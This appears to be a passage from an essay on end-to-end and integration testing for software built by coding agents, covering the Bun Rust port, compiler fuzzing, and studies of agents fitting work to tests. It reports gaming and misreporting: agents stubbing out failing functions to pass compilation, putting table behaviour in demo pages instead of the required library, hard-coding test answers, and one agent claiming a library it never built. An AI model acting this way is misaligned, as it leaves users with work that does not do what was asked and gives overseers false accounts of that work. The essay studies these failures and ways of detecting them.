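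Regehr gave each shortened program to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with GCC and LLVM as references for the right answer. Codex fixed 11 bugs, nearly all in how the compiler handled the size or sign of integers. The compiler then mistranslated none of about 200,000 programs from YARPGen and another 200,000 from Csmith. The true failure rate on programs from either generator is therefore probably below about 1 in 67,000.

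This partly answers Lattner. Regehr had thought the compiler might fit only its original tests, but fixing 11 bugs was enough to rule that out for the programs his tools generate. Those programs cover only part of C, and he expects more bugs outside that part. He also calls the 11 bugs basic mistakes that a serious compiler would not contain. The compiler had these bugs even though it passed 99% of the tests in most of the existing suites.

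### Translating Bun in 11 days

Bun runs JavaScript programs, installs the packages they need and tests them. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote the first version in Zig, a language in which programmers release memory by hand. Memory mistakes kept causing crashes and leaks, so he decided to try Rust, whose compiler rejects many such mistakes.

Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, reports that agents translated all 535,496 lines of Bun's Zig code to Rust in 11 days in May, at a cost of about $165,000. He estimates the same work would have taken three engineers a year. He is not a neutral judge, because Anthropic owns Bun and the agents ran on a pre-release version of its Claude Fable 5.

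Bun's developers had written its tests in TypeScript, a form of JavaScript, so the same tests could check both the Zig and Rust versions. On Linux, the suite had 60,624 tests that made nearly 1.4 million comparisons.

Sumner first spent about three hours with Claude working out how to express common Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude wrote up the results as a guide. Other agents then examined every field of every data structure and recorded how long its memory had to last. As a result, many of the shared decisions were written down before the work was split.

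After a trial on three files, the agents started on all 1,448. For each file, one agent wrote the translation, two reviewed it and a fourth applied their corrections. Two minutes in, agents that shared one copy of the project began using Git commands that set aside or discarded each other's unfinished work. Sumner banned those commands and later spread the agents over four copies, with 16 agents in each.

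When the translation was finished, two reviewers had checked every line, and none of the code worked. That is less surprising than it sounds, because Sumner had also banned the agents from running the Rust compiler, which is slow. The checks on the assembled program came afterwards:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Does each package of code compile? | About 16,000 errors, divided among 64 agents |
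| Does the program start? | Errors when linking the packages, then an immediate crash |
| Does it pass the test suite? | 972 test files failed at first, and 23 two days later |
| Does it pass on all six platforms at once? | Yes, on May 14 |

Some agents passed the first check, which required the packages to compile, by putting stubs in place of functions that had errors. Some also wrote long comments to justify their workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within hours.

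Every platform had passed the whole test suite at least once by May 11, but builds kept failing on one platform or another for three more days.

In the compiler project, an agent could test one file in a kernel otherwise compiled by GCC. Sumner couldn't test files this way, because he chose to translate everything at once rather than write temporary code to join the two languages. Nothing could run until everything compiled. After that, each failing test file was a separate job for an agent, as it had been early in the compiler project.

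### Mistakes that the test suite missed

Sumner merged the Rust version after it had passed the entire suite, with no tests skipped or deleted. By July, he knew of 19 regressions, all since fixed. Most came from code that looked the same in the two languages but behaved differently.

One involved assertions, statements that check a condition while a program runs. In Zig, Bun's code added an item to a list inside an assertion. The agents translated this almost word for word, using a form of Rust assertion that the compiler removes from release builds, the versions that users get. The item disappeared along with the assertion, and a feature that updates web pages during development sometimes broke. Python can do the same:

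```python
files = []

def add(name):
    files.append(name)
    return len(files)

assert add("refresh.js") == 1
print(files)
```

This prints `['refresh.js']` when run normally, but an empty list when run with Python's `-O` option, which removes assertions. The debug build of Bun worked, so testing only that build would have missed the fault.

Another regression began as a placeholder. Bun stores long filenames in blocks, and the Zig version had room for 2,048 in each. An agent wrote 64 instead and commented that the number was a stand-in until a later phase. No later phase replaced it, and the program's limit fell from 8.4 million long filenames to 270,272. The test suite passed, but Bun crashed on some real projects that exceeded the limit.

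Other checks continued after the merge. Agents carried out 11 rounds of security review, and a fuzzer, a program that feeds software generated inputs, ran Bun's parsers 100 billion times. This led to about 15 proposed fixes. Claude Code switched to the Rust version in June, and Sumner says hardly anyone noticed. Willison (2026) confirmed the switch by finding the names of 563 Rust source files inside the Claude Code program.

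Prisma, which runs customers' applications on Bun, found that the Rust version behaved better under its conditions than the stable Zig release, but said the translated code still needed review. The first update after the stable release of version 1.4, *Bun v1.4.1* (2026), fixed 202 issues in September. That count doesn't measure the port's mistakes, because Bun already had many open issues, and Bun says version 1.4 alone had fixed over 2,900.

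### Why most tasks have no such check

Both projects began with a definition of correct behaviour from outside the work. An agent that misread the C language could not change what GCC did, and one that misread a Zig file still had to pass tests that other people had relied on for years.

GCC was a more flexible test than Bun's test suite because it provides a reference result for any new program, which let Regehr check hundreds of thousands of them. Bun's suite covers only the cases written into it, and those evidently didn't include a project with more than 270,272 long filenames. The last Zig version of Bun could serve as a reference like GCC if someone ran it and the new version on large real projects and compared the results.

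References can also mislead. One of Bun's tests required an error for a settings file with 25,000 levels of nesting, because the Zig version ran out of stack memory. The Rust version uses less stack memory, so it read the file correctly and failed the test. The C standard leaves the results of some programs undefined, so two correct compilers may disagree on them. When Regehr accidentally gave Codex such a program, Codex's attempted fix went badly wrong, and he had to discard it.

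Most tasks that people give to agents have no existing test suite and no equivalent of GCC to compare results against. There was no earlier version of SAM's feature that could show an agent receiving its task. Lattner makes the same point about inventions, which have no test suite because the idea is new. When someone adds a feature to an existing program, the old version is a reference for everything that should stay the same, but not for the new behaviour.

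## What agents deliver when they can run the end-to-end tests

The tests for Carlini's compiler and for Bun ran the program that users wanted. Some products can't run alone and can be tested only through another program, so agents can pass every test without building what the user asked for. *Building to the Test*, a Microsoft study by Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026), found this in seven of the twelve runs where agents had access to the tests.

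### A table rebuilt as a library

Fluent UI is Microsoft's collection of components for web pages. Its table lets users select rows, sort and resize columns, and move between cells with the arrow keys. Microsoft wrote the table with React, a framework for building web interfaces. The agents had to reproduce it in another framework, Angular, as a library of components that other developers could import into their own applications. The instructions ruled out "monolithic demos". The React source code served as the specification, so the agents could look up what the table should do.

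A library shows nothing on screen until an application uses it, so the 222 tests exercised the table through demonstration pages in a browser. They accepted any page at the expected address. The React original passes all 222 tests.

Ma and colleagues used GitHub's Copilot command-line agent with two models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Each model did the task three times in each of three set-ups:

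- *No access.* The agent decides for itself how to check its work.
- *Access with a warning.* The agent can run the tests as often as it likes. It sees each test's name and whether it passed, but not the test's code. The instructions call the tests a development aid, not the goal.
- *Access without the warning.* The instructions tell the agent to run the tests, fix what fails, and stop when the tests pass and it has covered what the task requires.

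The last column below counts how many of four behaviours (selection, sorting, resizing and arrow-key navigation) came from code in the demonstration pages instead of the library.

| Set-up | Model | Tests passed, of 222 | Behaviours not from the library, of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No access | Claude Opus 4.7 | 177, 165, 189 | 0, 0, 0 |
| No access | GPT-5.5 | 148, 166, 173 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Access with a warning | Claude Opus 4.7 | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 0, 0 |
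| Access with a warning | GPT-5.5 | 221, 222, 161 | 3, 3, 0 |
| Access without the warning | Claude Opus 4.7 | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 1, 3 |
| Access without the warning | GPT-5.5 | 222, 221, 221 | 3, 4, 3 |

The agents without access to the end-to-end tests delivered real libraries that lacked between 33 and 74 of the tested behaviours. They had written unit tests, but none operated the table in a browser. One agent considered a browser test but decided against it because the unit tests covered the logic.

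The agents that ran the tests kept going until nearly all the tests passed. Claude ran them 35 to 114 times per run and worked for 65 to 221 minutes, compared with 17 to 27 minutes without access to them. The GPT-5.5 run that scored 161 had access but never ran the tests. It finished in about nine minutes, and its library was much like those of the agents without access.

### Switching off the library

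Ma and colleagues compared the library's code with the demonstration pages for each of the four behaviours in the twelve runs that had access to the end-to-end tests. In 8 of the 48 cases, the library had no working code for the behaviour. In another 12, the library's code was complete, but the page used its own copy instead of calling the library. One GPT-5.5 run delivered a single 1,758-line file with no library, but its final message listed "standalone table primitives" among what it had built.

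The researchers confirmed their reading of the code with a no-op test, which replaces a function's body with code that does nothing. If the score stays the same, the tests never depended on that function. This simplified example shows the idea for row selection:

```python
# The library that the user asked for
class Selection:
    def __init__(self):
        self.rows = set()
    def toggle(self, row):
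        self.rows ^= {row}

# The page that the tests operate
class Page:
    def __init__(self):
        self.chosen = set()
    def click(self, row):
        self.chosen ^= {row}    # its own copy

def end_to_end():
    page = Page()
    page.click(3)
    return page.chosen == {3}

assert end_to_end()             # passes
Selection.toggle = lambda self, row: None
assert end_to_end()             # still passes
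```

In two runs with a perfect score, disabling column resizing broke 12 of the 29 resizing tests in the Claude library and none in the GPT-5.5 library. The researchers repeated this for all 12 unused pieces of code, and no score changed. Disabling navigation code that two other pages did use broke 7 of the 34 navigation tests for one page and 15 for the other.

The no-op test shows that a high score is no evidence about whether the unused code works, but it doesn't show that the code is faulty. Ma and colleagues don't report running the browser tests on that code through a page of their own, and the agents with access wrote no unit tests. It is therefore unknown whether those 12 pieces work, and only the 8 missing ones are certain failures.

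Eighteen runs of one task with two models can show that this happens, but not how often, as Ma and colleagues note. The comparison between set-ups is also weaker than it looks in the table. The agents without access to the tests didn't build a page that the tests could use, so they had nowhere to put a second copy, and the researchers wrote a page for each library. One of these libraries had no code for arrow-key navigation, but the audit doesn't count this as missing. The agents with access also received the original's demonstration pages, so the tests weren't the only difference. Claude put behaviour in the page only in the runs without the warning, but three runs per set-up are too few to show that the warning prevented it.

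### The reverse of an integration gap

In seven of Ma and colleagues' runs, the complete system passed its check although a required part was missing or unused. A user of the clip site would notice its missing label. The table page was never connected to the required code, but it had its own copy of the behaviour, so nothing looked wrong.

Agents that relied on unit tests delivered libraries that failed 15% to 33% of the browser tests, while those that relied on the browser tests often delivered pages that worked without the library. Either check alone would have misled the user about what the agent had built.

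Saltzer and colleagues warned that the ends of a system can be hard to identify. A library's user is a developer who imports it, so an end-to-end check should begin in an application that the library's author didn't write. The researchers wrote their own pages of this kind for the agents without access, but these took between 1,240 and 3,392 lines of code for each library. The task fixed the names of the visible components but let each agent design its own selection and sorting services, so no single page could fit every library. Fixing the names of those services in advance would probably have let one page test every library.

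The no-op test takes less effort and works for any product whose required parts are known. It resembles mutation analysis but removes a whole function. Fonseca and colleagues used the same idea to test IronFleet's specification.

### Whether this is reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising a measured score without achieving what the score is supposed to measure. Ma and colleagues argue that their agents didn't do this, because a correct library passes all 222 tests, the agents couldn't read the tests, and the instructions always made the library the goal. On this view, the agents passed valid tests that didn't cover everything the user had asked for.

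These conditions don't separate the two cases well. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures reward hacking as the difference between an agent's pass rate on tests it can see and its pass rate on held-out tests, which it can't see or run. In the most extreme case, an agent asked to write a C compiler used GCC to work out the correct output for each visible test program and stored the answers in a 2,900-line table. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. A correct compiler would have passed the visible tests, so those tests were valid too. If Ma and colleagues had held out tests that imported the library directly, the runs with missing parts would have shown the same kind of difference.

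The *SpecBench* measure may be too broad, though. Carlini's compiler scores 97.8% on visible tests and 83.3% on held-out ones. The gap arises mainly because the compiler accepts invalid programs, such as one that passes three arguments to a function that takes two. According to Zhao and colleagues, the test suite used by the agents that built the compiler checked only valid programs. Such an omission needn't involve any attempt to exploit the tests.

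The agent's intent might distinguish the cases, but Ma and colleagues describe it inconsistently. In their introduction they say the agent isn't cheating, while in their discussion they describe "gaming a proxy it knows to be a proxy" and find that the agents' notes favour this reading. One GPT-5.5 agent planned to "implement only the behavior the harness can observe". But it called the library complete in its final message, which the researchers take to mean that it had not noticed the gap. Statements like these are weak evidence about what an agent knew.

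*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changed the tests of existing coding tasks to contradict the written instructions, so any agent that passed must have cheated. Hiding the tests cut this cheating to nearly zero. But the failure in *Building to the Test* occurred even though the agents never saw the test code. The remedy there is to check the requirement that the tests leave out.

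### Visible and held-out tests

Zhao and colleagues' 30 tasks range from a small parser to an operating system. The visible tests cover one feature each, and the held-out tests combine the same features, so comparing the two scores also measures how well a program's parts work together. Nearly every agent passed nearly all the visible tests. In one run, an agent building a database passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the held-out ones. It had written separate code for joining tables and for grouping rows, and the grouping code couldn't find columns that came from a join.

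The largest differences grew with the size of the program, by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in lines of code, though with a lot of scatter. When Zhao and colleagues also showed the agents tests that combined features, the difference fell from 35 points to 9 for the database task but rose by 25 points for the C compiler. Visible tests of the whole program help when an agent could have connected the parts but had no reason to, and help less when it isn't able to connect them.

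Other studies find differences of very different sizes:

- *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026) reports that 5.6% to 18.8% of programs that passed every visible check failed hidden ones.
- In *AgentSWE* (2026), coding agents had to build other agents. Eleven runs scored at least 90 on the visible cases, but averaged 9.9 on the held-out cases. One of them had hard-coded the answers to its two visible cases.
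- In the *FeatureArc* experiments, Wang and colleagues found that 52.7% of stages that ended with the agent's own tests passing also passed the hidden tests. For stages that ended with a failing test, the figure was 45.2%, so an agent's own tests told a user little.

A held-out test catches an agent that has fitted its work to particular cases. But a held-out test that operated the same demonstration page wouldn't have caught the unused table library, because the page did behave correctly. To catch a missing requirement, hidden tests have to cover it, as the *FeatureArc* tests did when they called functions by name. About 11% of all failed stages in *FeatureArc* failed because interface mismatches, such as missing functions or wrong types, kept the tests from compiling against the agent's code.

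### What a failing test can reveal

An agent can repair more if it learns why a test of the whole failed, but it can also fit its work to that feedback. A bare message is sometimes enough, as Cuadron and Gupta found for silent misses. In *BackendForge*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this with complete web services. Their agents had a written specification and a machine-readable list of the requests each service had to accept. Hidden tests then sent requests to the finished service.

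In one experiment, the agent could run the hidden tests while it worked. It learned only whether they had passed and, if not, whether the service had failed to build, start or answer correctly. With this access, DeepSeek V4 Pro completed 7 of 56 services, up from 2. On one of the other services, it submitted its work after nine failures, although it could have kept trying.

The same tests provided the feedback and decided success, so the seven services had no independent check. In the main experiment, adding 640 tests to the original 7,250 reduced the number of services GPT-5.5 completed from 31 to 16, so further tests might have exposed faults in the seven too.

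Telling a model only whether its code passed a test doesn't make up for a poor test. In *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025), models fixed reported bugs and checked the fixes with tests that a model had written from the bug reports. Of the 22 fixes by Claude 3.7 Sonnet that passed the written test only after revision, 14 failed the project's real tests. When the model learned only that the written test had failed, and not what it contained, 8 of 14 such fixes failed the real tests. Both samples are small.

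How much an agent can fit to a hidden check depends partly on how much information the feedback contains. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026), Bertran, Roth and Wu studied agents that train machine-learning models and submit them for scoring on hidden examples. Across eight datasets, agents that learned only whether each model beat the best so far did as well as or better than agents that saw the full score.

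Bertran and colleagues also prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, measured accuracy differs from true accuracy by at most √(ln(2N/δ) / 2n), where N is the number of different feedback histories an agent could have seen and n is the number of hidden examples. An agent that makes up to 50 submissions could reach its seventh improvement through about 14 million histories. But the limit depends on N only through its logarithm, so with 5,000 examples it is 2.4 percentage points at the first improvement and 4.7 at the seventh.

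Software projects rarely have 5,000 independent end-to-end tests. With 222, the same calculation gives 11 and 22 points. The formula also holds only if the hidden examples are a random sample of the cases that matter. The table tests weren't such a sample, since none of them checked whether the page used the library, and limiting feedback can't fix that.

In *ImpossibleBench*, giving models several attempts with feedback raised their average pass rate on ordinary tasks from 80% to 83%, but also raised their average cheating rate on impossible tasks from 33% to 38%. Letting them stop and ask for human help cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9%, but reduced Claude Opus 4.1's much less.

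Several projects now limit the test information that reaches the agent. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a system that holds back some test cases and reveals only their overall pass rate, not the details of any failure. With 19 cases held back, their pass rate rose about as much as that of the visible cases, but with only four to eight, a single case changes the rate by 12 to 25 points. *SoL-Pi* (2026) is stricter. It rejects any candidate that fails the held-out check and never returns the result to the search. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) shows how easily test information can leak. In its first study, the failure report printed the expected answers, which the researchers removed before the second study.

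Ma and colleagues propose testing several options between full access to the tests and none: a limited number of test runs, only the count of passing tests, a single verdict at the end, or a check of the code's structure before any tests run. A structural check could reject a page that doesn't import the library, and the agent would learn nothing about the browser tests.

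## How much end-to-end checking to keep

A thorough end-to-end check missed the unused table library, but even a brief one would have caught most of the other failures. The table lists the main cases, with the lowest-effort check that would have caught each.

| Case | Kind of gap | Why the checks on the parts missed it | Cheapest check that would have caught it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT gateway | A fault between two checked steps | The second check took damaged data as correct | A checksum of the whole file, compared at the ends |
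| Starliner's timer | Interface mismatch | One simulation ended at separation, and the next began with its own timer value | The joint simulation, continued for a few minutes |
| Starliner's jet map | Stand-in that differs from the real part | The emulator lacked the correct map | The same test with the real controller |
| SAM's idle agent | Missing connection | No test went from the task runner to a working agent | One submitted task |
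| Two halves of a class | Interface mismatch | Each half's tests would use its author's data layout | A test that adds a score and then gets the average |
| Photos turned and cropped | Interference | Each agent worked in its own copy | Both features' tests, run on the merged code |
| The shop's old prices | Inconsistent assumption | Each change worked without the other | A test that looks up a price, changes it and looks it up again |
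| Chapar's servers | Stand-in that differs from the real part | The proof assumed a network that never repeats a message | A test that delivers an old message twice |
| Cleo's decorators | Interference | The new request's tests ignored older behaviour | The previous request's tests, run again |
| Kernel files that fail in pairs | Probably interface mismatch | Files from GCC hid the fault | A kernel with both files from the new compiler |
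| Unused table library | The reverse: the whole worked without a required part | The browser tests never depended on the library | The browser tests, with the library's functions emptied |

In eight of the eleven cases, running the real parts together once on ordinary input would have caught the failure. The other three needed more checking. The MIT gateway damaged only some files, so every transfer had to be checked. Chapar's servers fail only when the network repeats a message, so a tester has to cause the repeat on purpose. The table library needed a check on a part after the whole had passed.

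These checks seem to take less work in hindsight than they do in practice. Before a failure, nobody knows which interface is faulty, so a team has to decide how many interfaces to check, how many runs to make and when to make them.

### Counting the interfaces

A task with n parts has n(n − 1)/2 pairs of parts that might conflict. The eight pull requests in SAM's feature form 28 pairs, and 16 parts would form 120.

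Even a small risk per pair adds up. If each of 28 pairs has an independent 1% chance of clashing, the chance of at least one clash is 25%, and at 5% per pair it is 76%. Real risks overlap, as Uber's engineers found, so these figures are probably too high.

Many pairs also cannot conflict. If eight parts run in a row and each passes data only to the next, there are seven interfaces. But parts that never call each other can still conflict over data they share, as the shop's `price` and `set_prices` did. A useful count therefore includes every pair in which one part calls the other or reads data that the other writes.

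A program can compare all 28 pairs without running them, which takes little compute. Its results can help decide where to write the first integration tests. But Chacón Sartori's detector missed over a third of the joined classes that failed, so a program like this can't show that the pairs it doesn't flag work together.

A team can need fewer tests than it has interfaces, because one end-to-end run can cross many of them. For example, a task submitted to SAM passes through the user interface, task runner, server program and Claude Code. A few such runs can cross every interface in a small system at least once. Separate integration tests take more work to write, but they show which interface failed and can try several inputs at each one.

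Checking pairs might not be enough. Eight parts also form 56 groups of three and 247 groups of two or more. Nobody could test every group in a larger system, so it matters how often a failure requires three or more conditions at once.

### How many conditions a fault needs

*Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) counted how many input conditions had to hold together to trigger a failure in a program. Slides Kuhn later presented for NASA describe a device that failed when its altitude setting was 0 metres and its flow rate was below 2.2 litres a minute. The faulty code sat inside two nested conditions, so only a test that met both could reach it.

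Pairwise testing is a way to catch such faults without trying every combination. The tester chooses inputs so that every value of each setting appears at least once with every value of every other setting. Suppose the clip site behaves differently for short and long clips, on phones and desktops, and for a clip's owner and other visitors. There are eight combinations, but four tests cover every pair:

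| Test | Clip | Device | Viewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Short | Phone | Owner |
| 2 | Short | Desktop | Visitor |
| 3 | Long | Phone | Visitor |
| 4 | Long | Desktop | Owner |

These tests would expose any fault that depends on one or two of the settings, such as a wrong label for long clips on phones. They would miss a fault that depends on three settings and appears only when a visitor watches a short clip on a phone.

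The saving grows quickly with the number of settings. Twenty settings with ten values each have 10^20 combinations but only 19,000 pairs of values. Each test covers 190 pairs, so covering them all takes at least 100 tests. Kuhn and colleagues cite a tool that needs 180. Covering every group of four values takes about 20,000 tests.

Kuhn and colleagues studied 329 error reports from a large system for scientific data at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center and compared them with earlier studies. Across all this software, most failures needed only one condition, and none needed more than six. The earlier studies show how much pairwise testing would catch:

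| Software | Faults that all pairs would reveal | Most conditions needed |
|---|---|---|
| Recalled medical devices (109 cases) | 97% | 4 |
| Early versions of the Mozilla browser and Apache web server | Over 70% | 6 |
| Planner on a NASA spacecraft: wrong plans, or failure to find one | Over 80% | Not studied |
| Same planner: engine and interface bugs | About half | Not studied |

The last row matters most here and is the least encouraging. An interface bug in the planner was much more likely to go undetected than a bug in its plans. Kuhn's institute, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), now advises against testing only pairs of values. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* recommends covering all combinations of four to six values, which in several studies found every fault that exhaustive testing found.

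These results don't show that testing every pair of parts is enough. The conditions are input values, and a fault that needs two of them may lie inside a single function. The medical study left out 233 of 342 recalls because their records did not show what had triggered the failure, and those may include the complicated ones. Kuhn and colleagues also warn that the method may be less suited to software whose behaviour depends on the order of events. Several of the agents' failures depend on order. The shop shows an old price only after someone looks up a price, changes it in bulk and looks it up again, and Starliner's software read the right clock too early.

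Failures in finished products were no harder to trigger than those found during development, which surprised the researchers. They mention the Ariane 5 rocket, which was lost because its software could handle the conditions of Ariane 4 but not Ariane 5's higher horizontal speed. One simulated flight at Ariane 5's real speed would have created the conditions for that failure.

If each end-to-end test takes 30 minutes, testing 180 combinations of values takes 90 hours, and testing 20,000 takes more than a year. Combinations are therefore better tested mainly on single parts and pairs of parts, with a few realistic cases run end to end.

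### The case against integrated tests

J. B. Rainsberger, a software consultant, thinks programmers rely far too much on integration tests, which run several parts of a program together. In his 2009 talk *Integration Tests Are a Scam*, he told programmers that they were probably writing 2% to 5% of the integration tests they would need to test thoroughly. He added that when such a test fails, it doesn't show which part is broken.

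He later changed the term to "integrated tests", meaning tests whose result depends on several interesting parts of a system. On his blog, The Code Whisperer, he describes a vicious circle. A team finds bugs although all its tests pass, so it adds integrated tests. These put less pressure on programmers to keep the parts separate, so the design becomes more tangled. Small tests then become harder to write, so the team writes fewer of them and more bugs get through.

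His alternative has two halves. A collaboration test runs the caller with a stand-in for the part it calls. A contract test then checks that the real part behaves as the stand-in did, like the shared test for the mock and the real workspace. For the clip site, using the original `clip_length` and `label`:

```python
def stub_length(frames, fps):
    return {(4500, 25): 180000}[frames, fps]

def page_label(frames, fps, length):
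    return label(length(frames, fps))

# Collaboration test
assert page_label(4500, 25, stub_length) == "3:00"            # passes

# Contract test
assert clip_length(4500, 25) == stub_length(4500, 25)         # fails
```

The second test finds the confusion over units without running the two real functions together. The number of tests also grows more slowly than if every route were tested end to end. If three parts in a row each have ten behaviours, there are up to 1,000 routes through the whole, but 30 tests of the parts plus ten contract tests at each of the two boundaries come to 50 tests.

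This method would have caught several of the failures in the first table, including the one that Boeing's emulator hid. But it depends on somebody writing both kinds of test. Rainsberger says in The Code Whisperer that most programmers write good collaboration tests but forget the contract tests, which causes integration problems. He also admits that the two can contradict each other, and that someone can change a stand-in without noticing that it no longer matches. When agents divide the work, the collaboration test belongs to one subtask and the contract test to another, so neither agent is responsible for matching them. The method also can't find a call that nobody wrote, such as the one missing in SAM.

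Rainsberger's position is narrower than his title suggests. He objects to integrated tests that programmers use to check basic correctness. He accepts end-to-end tests that show customers a feature is present, and he writes a few integrated tests for software that others control. *Beware the Integrated Tests Scam*, a later keynote, conceded that integrated tests "aren't always a scam", though he defended the argument again in *Are Integrated Tests a Scam?*, a 2026 interview for The Marco Show. For SAM, one submitted task would probably count as a test for customers.

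### Google's advice and the replies

*Just Say No to More End-to-End Tests* (Wacker, 2015), by a tester at Google, makes a more practical case against adding such tests. It describes an imaginary team, based on real experiences, that builds an online document editor. The team runs its end-to-end tests every night and can't finish a release until 90% of them pass. One day before the deadline, signing in is broken, so 95% of the tests fail. Over the next week, another team's faulty build, a bad fix and lab hardware failures each spoil some results. Big bugs keep the team from finding small ones, and the release is a week late.

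Wacker acknowledges that the tests did find real bugs. But he argues that users benefit from bug fixes rather than from failing tests, so a good test should be fast, reliable and precise about where the fault is. Unit tests meet these criteria best. If two units might not fit together, he recommends an integration test of just those two. As a first guess, he suggests 70% unit tests, 20% integration tests and 10% end-to-end tests.

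Wacker's preference for two-part tests fits most of the cases in the table, since Starliner's timer, the two halves of a class and the shop's prices each involve two parts. His emphasis on precision also suits agents. Cuadron and Gupta found that telling an agent once which tests had failed helped as much as about three rounds of telling it only that verification had failed.

His percentages are less useful. Ten per cent of SAM's 828 tests would be about 83 end-to-end tests, but a single one would have been enough to find the fault. Meiklejohn's social app had 154 end-to-end tests, and none of them submitted the form for a new post. Wacker offered a better guide when he asked one of his readers where a team would put its end-to-end tests if it could write only ten.

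Readers objected to the post. One had seen defects reach customers because a team had no time to run all its end-to-end tests, and said those tests would have caught them. Wacker, replying to earlier comments, had already suggested that higher quality may not be worth it if delivery takes twice as long. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on the product, since a team can correct a web page in an hour but can't recall a spacecraft. A year later, Google's testing blog was less critical of end-to-end tests. Bender (2016), in *What Makes a Good End-to-End Test?*, calls them a critical part of balanced testing, while agreeing that they are slower, less reliable and more expensive to maintain.

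Others want the balance to shift towards integration tests. Dodds (2019) takes this position in *Write tests. Not too many. Mostly integration*, a title he borrowed from a tweet by Guillermo Rauch. In *How to know what to test*, he argues that tests give more confidence the more they resemble the way people use the software. Willison (2024) quotes another programmer who finds integration tests more useful than unit tests because they stay valid when someone rewrites the code underneath.

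That last advantage should matter with agents, which can rewrite a part completely from one session to the next. A test of how two parts behave together still applies after the rewrite, while a test of one part's internal functions may not run. Dodds's principle also explains why Meiklejohn's tests, which created posts through a shortcut that no user has, missed the form. But applying the principle requires knowing who the user is. Browser tests resembled the way people use a table, not the way developers use a library.

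The dispute is mostly about how to check pairs of parts. Rainsberger would match two small tests, while Wacker and Dodds would run the real parts together. When different agents write the parts, running them together is the safer default because it works even if neither agent has stated its assumptions. Matched tests are worth the extra care when the real part is slow or expensive, like SAM's servers.

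### How unreliable tests limit the number

End-to-end tests sometimes fail for reasons unrelated to the code, such as a slow network. If each test fails this way 1% of the time, independently, a set of ten raises a false alarm in about 10% of runs, and a set of 50 in about 39%.

Cuadron and Gupta deliberately gave agents wrong verdicts on their work. About 98% of the unnecessary repairs made after a false alarm left the work passing, which suggests that a single false alarm does little harm. Checking lost little of its benefit when false alarms affected one in ten correct submissions, but most of it when they affected one in two. Ten slightly unreliable tests together should therefore do little harm, while 50 could do a lot.

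Rerunning a failed test removes most false alarms, since a random failure with a 1% chance rarely happens twice in a row. But rerunning would also hide a fault like the MIT gateway's, which usually disappeared on the second attempt. A team that reruns tests should therefore record which tests failed once and then passed.

### What a run without failures shows

Suppose the whole system passes all n test runs. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^n. If we rule out rates that would produce a clean result less than 5% of the time, the highest remaining rate solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05. For large n, this 95% confidence limit is close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

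| Highest failure rate to rule out | Clean runs needed | Runs needed if one fails |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |

The same calculation gives a limit of about 1 in 67,000 for Regehr's 200,000 random programs. A single successful run leaves any failure rate below 95% plausible, but it is still worth doing because it would expose a fault that occurs every time, like SAM's. The MIT gateway damaged a 50,000-byte file only about 5% of the time, so a tester would have needed about 60 transfers for a 95% chance of seeing the damage.

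The arithmetic assumes several things:

- The runs are independent. In software without randomness, 299 runs on the same clip are worth one.
- The inputs are a random sample of what users will do. Short clips say nothing about a ten-hour recording. Nor do cases that an agent has already fitted its work to.
- The check recognises every failure. A test that only looks for a label accepts 0:00.
- The system does not change. After an agent edits a shared part, the earlier runs describe a different program.

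Runs of the parts can stand in for runs of the whole only if we also assume that the whole works whenever every part does. Suppose it does, and 20 parts that fail independently each pass 59 runs. The chance of so many clean results is the same as the chance of 59 clean runs of the whole, so we can conclude with the same confidence that the whole fails less than 5% of the time. With an integration gap, the whole can fail even though every part works, and more runs of the parts can't fix that. The page would still show 0:00 after 10,000 clean runs each of `clip_length` and `label`.

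### When to run the full test

Suppose 16 agents each finish a part, the parts merge into the main version one at a time, and the full test takes 30 minutes. Testing after every merge then takes 8 hours.

The alternative is to merge all 16 and test once. If one merge makes that test fail, testing the first eight merges alone shows which half contains it. Three more tests, each halving the remaining candidates, identify the merge. The five tests take 2.5 hours in total.

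The search assumes that the version before the first merge worked and that the fault, once present, makes every later test fail. If two parts conflict, the search finds the one merged later, and Zeller's method can then find the other.

One compromise is to test after every four merges. The times below include another full test after the repair. The last column shows the average number of parts merged after the faulty one before a test reveals the fault, assuming each of the 16 parts is equally likely to be faulty.

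| When the full test runs | No faulty merge | One faulty merge | Parts merged on top of the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| After every merge | 8 h | 8.5 h | 0 |
| After every four merges | 2 h | 3.5 h | 1.5 |
| Once at the end | 0.5 h | 3 h | 7.5 |

Testing once looks best if only testing time counts. Its advantage shrinks as the number of faults grows, because each fault needs its own search. With four faulty merges, testing once takes up to 10.5 hours, while testing after every merge takes 10 hours.

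The larger harm comes from work done on top of a fault. Cuadron and Gupta counted how many earlier requests were still failing when an agent began a new one. GPT-6 Astra failed 6% of new requests when no earlier ones were failing, 11% when one was, 22% when two were and 31% when three or more were. Some of this increase occurs because harder projects collect more failures. If the earlier failure caused the whole rise from 6% to 11%, faults with 7.5 parts built on each would cause about one extra failure for every three faults.

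Parts built correctly on a wrong foundation may also need changes. If one merge is faulty, testing every merge takes 5.5 hours longer than testing once but leaves 7.5 fewer parts to correct, so it saves time overall if each correction takes more than about 44 minutes. Testing after every four merges takes half an hour longer than testing once and leaves six fewer parts to correct, so it saves time if each correction takes more than five minutes. If only one project in four has a faulty merge, the five-minute threshold rises to 50 minutes.

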